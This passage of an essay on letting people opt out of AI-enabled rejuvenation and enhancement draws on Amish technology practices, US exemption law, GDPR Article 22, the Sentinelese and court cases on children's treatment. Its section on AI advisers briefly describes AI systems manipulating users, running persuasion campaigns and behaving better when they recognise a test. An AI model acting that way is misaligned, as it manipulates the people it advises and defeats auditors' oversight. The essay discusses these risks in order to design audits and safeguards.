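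The Amish also make it hard to leave. Many of their communities shun people who abandon the church, though practice varies. Members also depend heavily on one another. *You hold the whole world in your hand*, a study of Amish views on technology, describes churches as trying above all to limit technology's power to make individuals self-reliant. In Granovetter's terms, this probably raises people's thresholds for leaving. A farmer who needs his neighbours will think harder about leaving them than one who can do everything with machines. Since the 85 per cent who stay live under these conditions, we can't infer from that figure how many would stay if they lost nothing by leaving, or if the outside world offered them centuries of life and not just a car.

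Lindsay Ems, a media scholar who studied the Amish for three years, explains in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that their churches care much more about what a device would do to the community than about how it works. They don't reject inventions simply for being new. In one settlement, about 100 construction crews left home each day and needed telephones, but ministers worried that mobile phones would bring pornography and secret text messages. The settlement adopted the "black-box phone", a landline handset that connects to the mobile network and takes its power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is too bulky to carry around, the whole crew shares it, and everyone can hear the conversation.

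Another compromise is a word processor with no internet connection, which a Mennonite named Allen Hoover built for Amish and similar customers. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells perhaps 400 a year, and that some communities banned it for being too close to a computer. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, interviewed by WKNO (2013), counted about 40 Amish affiliations, which often reach different conclusions about technology. Members tend to try a new technology first, and leaders rule on it later. The Amish also watch their neighbours. "The Amish use us as an experiment," says the researcher Jameson Wetmore, quoted in UnHerd. Someone with a standing offer of rejuvenation might similarly let other people go first.

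Some Amish have already tried AI. In *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), the journalist Erik German visits a family in Holmes County, Ohio, whose church forbids smartphones but allows flip phones and filtered internet access. The father, a minister, had used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine to his wife. According to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, another man in the article called the chatbot from his flip phone to ask about an excavator. German calls the family early adopters, so the article is weak evidence of how common this is. But these cases suggest that banning a device may not keep out the services people use it for.

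The Amish live within a larger economy. Only a little over a third of the people in the two databases that Stone and colleagues used live on farms. Many of the rest sell to outsiders, including a furniture maker in Ems's account who doesn't use the internet. When his customers started ordering online, he signed up for a service that turns emails into faxes. An Amish man who runs a sandwich shop in Philadelphia told a reporter, in an article that Peaceful Societies (2017) summarises, "You have to do what you have to do to stay in business." The Amish also use modern medicine, rely on the state for roads and certain legal exemptions, and look for suitable governments, services and markets when choosing where to settle.

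These supports might not survive transformative AI. If machines could make a good oak table for $10, the furniture maker would depend on customers who still wanted one made by a person. Some might, since people already pay extra for handmade things. An Amish cancer patient today can take drugs that companies developed for millions of outsiders, but nobody would have much reason to develop new ones if outsiders no longer got cancer. The Amish show that a community can stay distinct for generations while its neighbours grow richer, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do so once its neighbours no longer needed its products and no longer got the same illnesses.

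The growth figures also make the old ways look a little stronger than they are, because they leave out any group that adopts cars. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) describes new church factions in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, some much more progressive than others. If one of these factions adopted cars, its members would no longer be counted, even if they kept their language, faith and farms.

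### Keeping up with the neighbours

Some people expect those who opt out to face overwhelming pressure. First Things' *"Savage Reservations" the Only Refuge from Transhumanism?* discusses a column by Dylan Evans, who feared that social pressure would one day force most people to enhance themselves and their children. Those who wanted to live and die naturally would have to retreat to reservations like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The magazine's writer called this too pessimistic, mainly because the technologies would probably not work in our lifetimes, a reason that would no longer apply if they did.

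Evans's fear is most plausible for what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods, whose value to a person depends on how she ranks against others. Suppose ten equally qualified people compete for a job worth $100,000 more than their next best option, and the employer picks at random among equals. Each has a one in ten chance, worth $10,000. An implant costs $5,000 and makes its owner beat anyone without one. The first person to buy it is certain to get the job and ends up $95,000 ahead of her next best option. Once nine people have implants, the tenth has no chance without one. Buying one restores her one in ten chance and leaves her $5,000 better off than refusing. So all ten buy the implant, and each ends up $5,000 worse off than if it had never gone on sale.

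This assumes that the implant only changes who wins. If it also made the winner better at the job, other people would gain, perhaps a great deal if the job was designing vaccines. Most cognitive enhancement would probably be partly positional and partly useful in itself. Rejuvenation is less positional, because a neighbour's healthy knees don't make Joan's any worse. But her grandson might wait a long time for promotion if nobody above him ever retired.

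The obvious reply to Evans is that most of this pressure comes from having to earn a living. If machines did all the work and everyone received a decent income regardless, nobody would have to compete for a job, and people could refuse the implant and still pay their rent. This is a strong reply, because such an income would remove the pressure that people are least able to resist and leave an unenhanced person in a transformed society freer in one way than most workers are today. But the income would have to be secure. If a government could cut it for people who refused enhancement, they would be under more pressure than before, because they would have no wages to fall back on.

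Besides wages, people compete for partners, public office, admiration and houses with sea views. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed Americans about luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex, which nobody needs to earn a living. Of those who had bought such products for themselves, 44 per cent preferred a world without these brands, as did 69 per cent of those who owned none. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many people would feel pressure to keep up even if they were financially secure.

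People often care about their rank only within a small group, though. A club runner competes with others of her own age and isn't ashamed of losing to an Olympic champion. Unenhanced chess players could hold their own tournaments, as human players have done since computers overtook them. Some Amish districts go further and limit the competition itself. According to Peaceful Societies, they forbid buttons, which they consider a sign of pride, and fasten their clothes with pins. An enclave could protect Joan's standing in much the same way, as long as she cared mostly about what people inside it thought of her. It would do less for her daughter if the daughter hoped to marry someone outside.

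### Would a copy of the old town do?

If the people of the old town have left, a simulation could give Joan the parish as it was in 2025, with a full choir, a hardware shop and a funeral tea most weeks.

Nozick's experience machine, also from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is the standard test for such proposals. He imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, while she floated in a tank and believed it was all real. He thought people would have reason to refuse, because they want to do things and not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with something deeper than a world other people designed.

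Critics suspect that people reject the machine partly because they are attached to the lives they have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported asking students to imagine they had always been in such a machine and could now return to their real lives. When he told them nothing about what those lives were like, close to half chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, nearly all of them should have left. This weakens Nozick's argument, but it doesn't support putting Joan in a simulation, because her real life is the one she is attached to. Attachment and contact with reality both give her reason to stay out.

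She is attached to particular people and places. She wants her own daughter to visit, and a simulated woman with her daughter's face and voice would be a different person, or not a person at all. The churchyard matters to her because her husband is buried there. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real, although they are digital. Even if he is right and a digital grave would be real, her husband would not be buried in it.

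A shared simulation would avoid part of this objection. If her daughter and the choir joined her there, she would be talking to the people she loves in an artificial place, which may not be so different from talking to them by telephone. But the original problem was that they had moved on to another life, and if they won't come back to the real parish, they may not want to spend every Sunday in a virtual one either.

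The designers would then have to create the other parishioners. If the simulated parishioners were conscious, the designers would be making new people who grow old and die so that Joan could have company, and it is hard to see how her preference could justify that. If they weren't conscious, she would be singing alone. Hiring actors to live in a real copy of the town would avoid this dilemma, since actors are conscious and can go home. But the woman who told Joan about her hip trouble over the sandwiches would be an actor with healthy hips, paid to complain about them.

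Making Joan forget that she had entered a simulation wouldn't help either. She would stop objecting, but she would still have lost the real parish.

Substitutes could still work for some parts of Joan's life. If she likes the view from her kitchen mainly for how it looks, a good screen could replace it when someone builds on the field. A tea made by a machine may be as good as one made by a person if she only wants a cup of tea. Joan is the best judge of which parts of her life can be replaced this way, and anyone offering her a copy should tell her that it is one.

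### How much change is ordinary?

Even if every neighbour stayed and nobody simulated anything, it would be unclear what keeping Joan's life the same would involve. Her grandmother grew up before antibiotics, her mother before most homes had a television, and Joan before the internet. Each of them thought her own life was ordinary. A town that kept the shops, songs and medicine of 2025 for a hundred years would be odd, and unlike the town Joan grew up in, where people expected their children to have things they hadn't had.

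The Amish have changed too. Until about a century ago, according to Peaceful Societies, many of them used much the same technology as their rural neighbours. They began to review inventions carefully when cars and electricity spread, and have accepted some and refused others ever since. The main thing they have kept is the habit of deciding together, at their own speed.

Perhaps Joan similarly wants only as much change as she is used to. But modest changes add up, as they do in economic growth. If an enclave's lifespans started at 80 and kept rising as fast as American life expectancy did in the twentieth century, they would reach 140 in two centuries. (Much of the American rise came from fewer children dying, so it may be a poor guide to how long adults could live.) Joan can't imagine becoming a healthy woman of 140, yet the enclave's members would then live about that long, without any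 generation having accepted more change than hers did.

Joan could reply that she objects to the speed of the change. If lifespans rise over two centuries, each generation can still grow old alongside its friends, which is what she wanted. That is a sensible answer, but it means an opt-out would have to protect a pace of change rather than a fixed way of living, and Joan's daughter may well want a faster pace.

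## What would a working opt-out scheme need?

Nobody can promise Joan that her friends will stay or that her town will change slowly. But a government could promise that nobody will transform her without her agreement, that she will have what she needs to live, and that she can change her mind. It would have to keep those promises for decades, and existing laws give some idea of what could go wrong.

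### An opt-out with conditions

The Amish object to Social Security, the American public pension system, because they believe they have a religious duty to look after their own old and needy members. Congress has exempted some of them since the 1960s. Under *Internal Revenue Code § 1402*, a self-employed person may apply for exemption from the tax if she belongs to a recognised religious sect whose established teachings make her conscientiously opposed to public or private insurance that pays out for death, disability, old age, retirement or medical care. She must prove her membership and waive all Social Security and Medicare benefits, and she can't apply once any such benefit has become payable. Officials must also find that the sect has these teachings, that its members have long made reasonable provision for their dependants, and that it has existed continuously since 31 December 1950.

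Generally only Amish and Mennonite congregations qualify for the religious exemption from Social Security taxes, according to the Social Security Administration's *Services of Individuals Exempt From Social Security Taxes* (2004). A follower of the Indian guru Sai Baba also objected to insurance on religious grounds, but a court denied him the exemption in 1976 because his faith did not provide for its dependent members.

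That case appears in a footnote to the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Lee* (1982), which explains why the exemption is so narrow. Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, employed other Amish and paid no Social Security tax on their wages. The government billed him for more than $27,000, so he paid $91 of it and sued to get it back. The judges accepted that the tax violated his faith but ruled against him. They thought a compulsory national system couldn't cope with exceptions for every belief, since a pacifist could then withhold the share of her income tax that paid for war. They also thought that exempting an employer would impose his religion on his workers. Congress addressed this second concern in 1988, and under the US Code's *Exemption for employers and their employees* (2021), employer and employee are exempt if both belong to such a sect and both apply.

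Terms like these would exclude most people who refuse transformation. Agnes might qualify if her church taught that God forbids the treatment. Joan wouldn't, because she just likes an ordinary life, and neither would anyone in a village founded in response to transformative AI, because the village didn't exist in 1950. A pension system has some reason to be this strict because it needs contributors, and conditions are also easier to defend when Joan asks other people for money. But a clinic doesn't need her as a patient, so she shouldn't have to prove anything about her religion to turn down an injection.

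### What happens to people who don't answer

Any scheme needs a default for people who never reply. Suppose 1,000 adults in Joan's town ignore the letter offering rejuvenation, and 700 of them would accept if someone asked in person. Counting silence as a yes would mean treating 300 people who don't want it, while counting it as a no would leave 700 people untreated, though a nurse could still visit and ask them. If 1 per cent of those 700 die each year, about seven would die in the first year, so the visits should happen soon. I think silence should still count as a no, because the clinic can treat someone late but may not be able to undo a treatment.

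Lawmakers can change a default by rewording a rule. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in some similarly significant way, such as when a computer turns down a loan application. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented.

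AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes Article 22 as a general ban on automated decisions and says the European Commission wants to abandon that ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected that the Commission's proposal moved away from a ban with limited exceptions. Under a ban, a company has to show that an exception applies, but if automated decisions are generally allowed, the person affected has to find out about the decision and complain. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise between member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22. Member states were still negotiating the wider package in late May, when they received the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

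The exceptions could also weaken the protection without any change in the law. If every bank requires customers to consent to automated vetting, Joan must consent or do without an account. So an opt-out also needs a rule that people who refuse can still get essential services on tolerable terms. The word "solely" leaves another gap. A clerk who approves 400 computer recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and it is doubtful that he is deciding anything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

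### Who should advise Joan?

If nobody had told Peter that the treatment takes an afternoon, he would have died because of a misunderstanding. Someone has to explain the options, but most of the people Joan trusts have something at stake. Her daughter wants her to live, her priest wants to keep his parish, and the clinic wants to be paid. So she should hear from more than one adviser, and the scheme should pay its own advisers the same whatever she decides.

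An AI adviser might know more than any of them. Ji argues that such a system should state what it can't know and which values its recommendations assume. The institutions that use it should keep lasting records of those assumptions and show the alternatives until the person commits herself. Ji also points out that a recommendation is one input among many for a well-supported person but may dominate the decision of someone with few trusted guides. Joan may therefore need more protection at 85, when most of her friends have moved on, than at 60.

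It would be hard to show that the adviser had not steered her. One possible test is to assign 3,000 undecided adults at random to three groups of 1,000. One group talks to the clinic's AI, another to an AI that the parish chose, and the third to a nurse with a leaflet. Suppose 70, 45 and 50 per cent accept the treatment. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points between two groups this size, so the clinic's AI is almost certainly leading more people to accept, though it might be doing so simply by explaining the treatment better.

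Auditors would then have to examine how the system influences people. They could test it with two imaginary users, identical except that one leans towards accepting and the other towards refusing, and see whether it raises equally serious doubts with both. They could check whether it brings the subject up when people are lonely. They could also apply the earlier test for manipulation by showing real users how the system chose its arguments and asking them to decide again a month later. These checks should include real conversations, because a system that can recognise a test may behave better during one.

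Passing the test would be decent evidence that the adviser doesn't manipulate people in general, but no test could show what Joan would have decided without the adviser. She can at least have a record of the conversation, a second adviser from a different maker, and time to think.

### A record, and the means to live by it

Other people can only honour Joan's decision if they know about it. If she has a stroke, the ambulance crew will need to know within seconds what they may do, so a "no" on a register isn't enough. She might accept antibiotics and a new hip, refuse any implant, and allow rejuvenation only if she is awake to agree to it. A salesman should be told only that he may not approach her, because knowing her reasons would help him write a better pitch.

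The record should also bind only Joan. According to the Social Security Administration's *Exemptions for Members of Certain Religious Groups* (2005), a church employee who applies for the American waiver must give up anyone's right to benefits based on her earnings, which could include her widower's. That is defensible for a pension she never paid towards, but Joan's refusal shouldn't affect her daughter's right to treatment.

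Under the American scheme, roughly, people pay nothing in and take nothing out. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result in Lee's case but not the reasoning, thought a wider exemption would probably have saved the system money, because the Amish would have given up more in benefits than they withheld in tax. This arrangement suits a young and growing community that looks after its own members. It would ruin Joan's parish, because the hospital ward for old people costs $6 million, which is $600 each if all 10,000 adults pay and $30,000 each if only the 200 refusers do. If the town copied the American conditions, the refusers might also lose their exemption when they could no longer support their dependants, just as most of them were growing old.

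The argument against Lee helps Joan. Public insurance fails if the people who expect to need little can leave, and in her town those people are the 9,800 who have stopped ageing. They would gladly stop paying for hip replacements they will never need, so the scheme has to keep them in. How large Joan's share of the new wealth should be is a separate question. But money alone would not get her a surgeon, so the scheme would also have to guarantee some services and prevent a majority tired of paying from cutting them.

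Joan also needs protection from people who won't accept her refusal. India keeps outsiders away from North Sentinel Island with an exclusion zone of five nautical miles, according to EBSCO, and arrests people who enter it. *US tourist arrested for entering forbidden Indian island* (Godbole, 2025) reports the case of a 24-year-old who landed there. Joan shares her streets with transformed people, so her protection would have to be rules about what they may do to her. Treating her in secret is easy to forbid. But a human police officer would find it much harder to notice a campaign of persuasion spread across forty friendly messages from different senders, so the enforcer would probably need an AI at least as capable as the one behind the campaign.

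### Review, exit and appeal

The standing offer in the earlier calculation reached many people only because it stayed open for decades, so somebody has to ask Joan again from time to time. An annual letter seems about right. She should be able to ask for fewer letters, or for none at all if she knows how to raise the subject herself.

Officials also need to review the arrangement itself. The American exemption ends if the member no longer shares the sect's teachings, or if the sect stops looking after its dependants. An opt-out from rejuvenation should not work like the separate exemption for ministers in the same part of the US Code, which is irrevocable. A minister has to apply by the tax deadline for his second year of significant ministry earnings, so a decision made at 26 can still bind him at 70.

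People who lose the other exemption can go back into Social Security, but on poor terms. According to the Social Security Administration's *Members of certain religious groups opposed to insurance*, the waiver ends with the exemption, and benefits then depend only on later earnings. Suppose a woman leaves the Amish at 55 and earns $4,000 a month for 12 years. Social Security bases pensions on a person's 35 highest-earning years, so 23 of hers count as zero and her average falls to about $1,370 a month (ignoring adjustments for wage growth). This is partly fair, because she paid no Social Security tax in those 23 years. But the longer people stay, the more leaving costs them and the harder it is to earn the money back. A clinic that charged Joan more for every year she had refused would put the same pressure on her and have less justification for it.

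Returning to the old life can be difficult too. An American who has become entitled to benefits can't apply for the exemption again. Joan's friends might likewise refuse to take back someone who had spent five years with an implant, and they might have good reasons, but they should tell her before she goes. Otherwise she can't know whether she is trying another life or leaving for good. (People raised inside an enclave have a further problem, because they never chose the life they would be leaving.)

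When any of this goes wrong, Joan needs somewhere to complain. Article 22 offers a useful minimum. Even where a contract or consent permits an automated decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. Joan would need the same rights if a doctor ignored her record or an official decided that she was no longer competent to refuse. Both enhanced and unenhanced people should hear her appeal, because a panel of only enhanced people might treat the refusal itself as a symptom, and a panel of only unenhanced people might not understand the evidence. The appeal must also be quick. Congress changed the law six years after Lee lost his case, and six years would be a large part of the life Joan has left at 85. Until her appeal is decided, nobody should do anything irreversible to her.

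### A protector that keeps its distance

An enforcer strong enough to protect a village from advanced AI could also easily change how the villagers live. If it caught everyone who fell off a ladder and calmed every quarrel before it started, the villagers would be safe, but they would lose the way of life it was supposed to protect. The enforcer should therefore work mainly at the village boundary and act inside only to stop serious violence, to help someone who asks, or to let someone leave. This restraint is difficult for a well-meaning protector, as India found in the Andaman Islands.

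The Sentinelese live on a small island in that chain. Estimates of their number range from about 150 to 300. Outlook Traveller's *USA citizen arrested in protected North Sentinel Island* dates the first peaceful contact to January 1991, when a team from India's Anthropological Survey visited. Officials made repeated friendly visits with coconuts and other gifts, but the islanders signalled to them to go if they lingered. The officials never learned much of the language. Anstice Justin, a former deputy director of the Survey who first went there in 1986, says in Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe*, "We don't even know how they identify themselves." The official visits had ended by 1997.

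Contact had gone badly for neighbouring peoples. *India : Andaman Islanders*, from the World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples, reports that the Great Andamanese fell from 5,000 to 36 in a century. It treats India's "friendly contact" policy, which exposed islanders to new diseases, as a key reason for recent declines. Most of the Great Andamanese had died earlier, under British rule. The Onge, another group, learned Hindi and began eating Indian food, and only about 98 were left.

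Anthropologists now recommend a "hands-off, eyes-on" approach. M. Sasikumar of the Anthropological Survey told The Hindu that he and his colleagues had drafted a policy document for the Sentinelese, but that only the islands' administration could adopt an official policy. Outsiders therefore draft, adopt and enforce the policy, while the Sentinelese can't appeal against it and may not know it exists.

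The usual excuse for not asking the Sentinelese whether they want contact is that asking would do too much damage. To make an informed choice, they would have to understand what the outside world offers, so someone would have to learn their language and spend a long time explaining. By then the visitors would already have ended the isolation that the islanders were being asked about, and might also have brought measles.

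Advanced AI could weaken this excuse but not remove it. Better medicine might make visits safe, and a machine might learn the language by listening from a distance, although that would mean bugging homes without permission. But nothing could make the information harmless. An islander who learned that people elsewhere no longer die of old age could refuse the treatment, but she would then bury her mother knowing it could have saved her. Her people have never had to live with that knowledge, and nobody could take it away without tampering with her memory.

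### Free, prior and informed consent

The international standard for dealing with indigenous peoples comes from a 2007 UN declaration that is not legally binding. Under it, a government should not move an indigenous people off their land without their free, prior and informed consent, and should consult them to obtain that consent before approving a project such as a mine there. Consent is free if nobody has coerced or manipulated them, prior if they give it before the work starts, and informed if they understand what the outsiders propose. They decide as a people, through their own institutions.

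The consent standard applies to outsiders who want to do something. A mining company needs consent, and so does a tourist bringing a coconut, but India doesn't need consent to stay away. The no-contact policy does quite well by this standard.

But staying away also harms people. A Sentinelese woman may die in childbirth a short boat trip from people who could have saved her, though she has never refused a hospital. The islanders' hostility is good evidence that they don't want strangers on their beach, but very weak evidence about whether they want medicine, which they may know nothing about. Their behaviour during the official visits suggests that some of them would accept gifts from people who didn't stay. A collective standard can also hide disagreement, since a mother with a sick child might welcome a doctor whom everyone else wanted to drive off.

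Nobody can ask the islanders whether they want to be informed without making contact, so the best option is probably to let them make the first move. After an American missionary died on the island in 2018, activists and researchers quoted in Mongabay-India's *Sentinelese in shadows a lesson in letting live* (2018) called for letting the islanders decide "the time and the intensity of the contact". India could keep a medical boat outside the zone, with an infection-free crew ready to help anyone who paddled out. This would give the islanders a way out, though they still couldn't ask for things they had never heard of.

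If medicine made contact safe, I think the case for total silence would be much weaker, because every generation would lose a great deal from that silence. Outsiders should still begin with something small, such as showing that they can set a broken leg, since they can't take back what they reveal.

None of this justifies keeping Joan in ignorance. She has never been isolated and already knows what the clinic offers, and telling her more about it doesn't bring disease.

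### Barriers to information

The firewalls in *Stratified Utopia* would deliberately create that kind of ignorance. The essay divides the future into ten levels. Level 0 is our world without factory farming or extreme poverty. At Level 2 people live for centuries, and by Level 7 the minds are no longer human in any meaningful sense.

According to the essay, the firewalls would have two advantages besides preserving the meaning of ordinary concerns. They would preserve each level's "genre", so that people who want a recognisable human life don't find themselves living in science fiction. They would also prevent interference from beings in the higher levels, who might offer trades, make arguments or change people's values just by broadcasting that they exist.

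The argument from genre doesn't seem to require ignorance. The Amish know what cars and smartphones are, and their lives are still recognisably Amish. The argument from meaning is a guess about psychology. Some people probably would lose heart, but Joan still worries about the rota even though astronomers have long told us that the Earth is a speck. Interference is a much better reason for a barrier, because a mind far cleverer than Joan's could perhaps talk her into anything. But the barrier only has to keep out messages from such a mind. A short, fixed description of life at other levels, checked by people from her own level, couldn't adapt to her weaknesses.

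Despite these advantages, the firewall takes away informed choice and, with it, most of the value of exit, because people can't ask to leave for a place they have never heard of. They also couldn't complain about the firewall or check whether its operators were honest, so the scheme would require a lot of trust in those operators.

A scheme that hid the transformation from its inhabitants would also be hard to start, because the first of them would have grown up knowing about it. They could agree to have their memories erased, but then the scheme would begin by altering the minds of people who wanted to keep theirs as they were. If they kept their memories, they would have to deceive their children for the rest of their lives. The secret would also be hard to keep. If the truth had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the villagers each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of reaching them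 within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). They would then learn about the other worlds and the deception at the same time.

A partial barrier would keep most of the benefit of a complete firewall. It could block advertising, personalised persuasion and uninvited visitors, while every adult still received a plain account of how people live elsewhere and how to join them. They could read it once and then ignore it. Villagers would lose some peace of mind, and a few would leave who might have been content if they had never known. But the villagers could vote to strengthen or loosen the barrier, which people behind a complete firewall could never do because they wouldn't know it existed.

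## May parents and communities opt out for their children?

The villagers could vote to loosen their barrier, but their children couldn't. Suppose Agnes's son Daniel lives in such a village, shares her belief that God forbids the treatment, and has an eight-year-old daughter called Lucy. Agnes gives up her own extra centuries when she refuses, but when Daniel refuses for Lucy, he gives up Lucy's, and she is too young to have accepted or rejected his faith. The arguments for respecting Agnes's refusal don't justify his, because they were about a competent adult deciding for herself. Mill explicitly excluded children from his principle of liberty.

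How much Daniel's refusal harms Lucy depends on whether the decision can wait. If rejuvenation works at any age, she loses nothing by growing from 8 to 18 without it, and she can accept the standing offer as an adult. She loses that chance if leukaemia kills her at 9 or if nobody ever tells her about the offer.

Some treatments might also work only in childhood. Cochlear implants, which send signals to the auditory nerve, already raise a similar problem. They help a child born deaf much more if she gets them in her first few years, so parents who wait for her to decide have largely made the choice for her. Some Deaf people have opposed early implants because they see deafness as belonging to a culture with its own language. Daniel would face the same problem with a cognitive implant that needed a growing brain.

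### A homeschool class in the year 3000

In a 2025 essay, Buck Shlegeris described how a community might keep outside ideas from its children for a thousand years. His example is American Christians who homeschool their children.

He expects the outside world to become more dangerous. AI systems could produce entertainment and social movements much faster than people do, try many variations, and keep whatever holds attention best. They could also manipulate ordinary people as carefully as swindlers now manipulate the very rich. A clever fraudster wouldn't spend a year studying a shop assistant today, but he might use a machine that could do it for a few dollars. Parents who wanted to shield a child from this would have good reason.

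AI would also make it easy to shield a child from outside ideas. Homeschooling parents now have to vet books, find lessons for every subject and live close to enough like-minded families, and outside ideas still get in. An AI could write thousands of novels that suited a church's values and were as gripping as secular bestsellers. It could teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, read every message a child received, and intervene when she began to doubt. Isolation also hurts children's careers today by leaving them without the right qualifications and contacts, but this would matter much less if nobody needed a job.

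Long life would then remove another source of change, because cultures change partly when the people in charge die and younger ones replace them. The elders who set a church's rules in 2025 could still be running it in 3025. Shlegeris imagines a pastor who asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI answers that its members will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it, and recommends filters, lessons and monitoring. In this scenario, a homeschool group still meets every Wednesday in the year 3000 to teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

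The scenario needs a lot of assumptions, and Shlegeris states several of them. AI systems don't seize power, and neither does a small group of people. Governments share the gains from AI widely enough that nobody has to work. They neither require every AI to show people a range of views nor give communities complete freedom to isolate themselves. This last assumption fits awkwardly with the ending, in which the isolation is nearly complete.

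He also relies on assumptions that he says less about. The AI must obey the parents even when a child asks it a direct question. The filters must keep blocking AI-made persuasion for centuries, although he expects both to improve. The elders must accept treatment for ageing while rejecting most of the outside world's ideas. Daniel's village wouldn't meet this last condition, because it refuses rejuvenation, so its leaders will keep dying.

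A community whose members never died would also have to limit births. The Amish double their number roughly every 20 years, even with deaths. At that rate, 200 people would become about 6.5 million in 300 years. The community would therefore probably have few children at any one time. This makes the scenario less alarming, since many members would be adults who had joined by choice. But a girl born there in 2100 could still be asking the same filtered tutor about the age of the Earth when she was 900.

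### Three Amish fathers and a $5 fine

American law already gives some parents a limited power to shield their children from the outside world. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish and Mennonite fathers took theirs out after the eighth grade, at 14 and 15, and a county court fined them $5 each. The fathers believed that high school would teach their children to value competition and worldly success when they should be learning farm work and preparing for baptism. An expert on the Amish testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their church community.

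The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The justices held that a state could override a legitimate claim to religious freedom only for an interest of the highest order that it couldn't serve in another way. They accepted that the state had a strong interest in education, but thought one or two more years of school would add little for children who had already completed eight and were learning a trade at home. Wisconsin also raised concerns about children who would later leave the Amish, but the justices called this speculative because nobody had shown that people with Amish skills and habits would become a burden on society.

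The justices also kept the exemption narrow. If the Amish had simply rejected modern values, as Henry Thoreau did when he went to live by Walden Pond, the Court would have given them no protection. So, as with the Social Security exemption, preferring ordinary life wouldn't be enough, and a newly founded village would struggle to match the three centuries of history that the Amish relied on. Justice White agreed with the result but found the case close. He thought some Amish children might want to be ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and he would have seen the case very differently if their parents had refused all schooling.

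Justice Douglas dissented in part because the majority had treated the case as a dispute between parents and the state, when he thought the child's future was at risk. A child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, he argued, and courts should hear from any child mature enough to have a view before granting an exemption. He noted that Wisconsin had only 256 Amish children of school age, so asking them all was feasible. Only one of the three children in the case, 15-year-old Frieda Yoder, had testified. She agreed with her father, so Douglas sided with him and dissented on the other two. The majority replied that nobody had accused these parents of overriding their children's wishes, and left open what should happen if parents did.

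Douglas was right that the children's views mattered, but asking them isn't enough. If a judge asked Lucy at 14 whether she was happy with village life, she might sincerely say yes without knowing that people elsewhere no longer grow old. The Amish children had at least attended school for eight years and could see what their neighbours had. The case therefore gives weak support to a sealed community, whose children would miss far more than two years of high school.

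### Storybooks and vaccines

For decades, several lower courts treated the Amish ruling as limited to its own facts. That changed in 2025 with *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. Montgomery County, Maryland, public schools used storybooks with LGBTQ themes and refused to let parents withdraw their young children from the lessons. According to Chalkbeat's *Could a Supreme Court decision on inclusive storybooks change school vaccine laws?* (2025), the Supreme Court's conservative majority held that parents must be able to opt their children out.

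In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers New York, explained the new rule. If a law substantially interferes with a child's religious development and threatens to undermine the beliefs her parents want to instil, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order, even if the law treats everyone alike.

New York ended its religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019, after the worst American measles outbreak in over 25 years. State officials later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The Amish sued and lost. In December 2025 the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Mahmoud*. According to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the Court had never before done this to a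 judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions.

In June 2026 the Second Circuit ruled against the Amish again. They had argued that a vaccination is worse than a storybook, because parents can counter a book's message at home but can't undo an injection. The judges replied that the kind of burden matters, not its weight, just as a heavy fine is a different kind of punishment from a short jail sentence even if the fine hurts more. The vaccine law doesn't teach children anything or make them affirm a belief. The judges also rejected the argument that isolated communities pose little risk to others. Nearly all the pupils in these schools were unvaccinated, and such clusters were New York's original concern.

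The law may not be settled. WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* reports that the Amish have asked the Supreme Court to take the case again. The Court has since refused two emergency requests from other parents, though Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have granted both. One came from a Catholic mother in New York. Her lawyer, Finn (2026), told the Court in *Emergency Application for Writ of Injunction Pending Appeal* that she would have to move her children to Florida while her husband stayed behind for work. The other came from a father in Maine. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that he is paying for remote lessons because his son can't enrol in eighth grade.

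Under these rulings, a government could fairly easily require a vaccine for Lucy, but it might struggle to require a lesson on rejuvenation. A lesson that presented long life as a good thing would look much like the Maryland storybooks. Even a plain account of rejuvenation might threaten what Daniel wants her to believe, so he might be able to withdraw her from the lesson she would most need to choose for herself one day.

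The vaccine rulings also give little support to compulsory rejuvenation. They rest on protecting other people from disease, and Lucy's ageing isn't contagious.

### When refusal could kill the child

Courts defer to parents much less when a child could die. Even in the Amish case, the Supreme Court said the state could limit parents' power if their decisions endangered a child's health or safety. In 1944 it had upheld the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who let her nine-year-old niece hand out religious literature in the street. The justices said that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves but not to make martyrs of their children. American and British courts regularly order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses, although some American states still give parents who rely on prayer a partial defence against charges of neglect.

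In an English case from 1990, a 15-year-old boy with leukaemia and his parents refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. The judge thought the boy intelligent but doubted that he understood how he would die, and allowed the hospital to treat him. When he turned 18, the court could no longer override his refusal. He refused again and died. The treatment let him make the final decision as an adult, though some people would call it pointless because it violated his faith and he died anyway.

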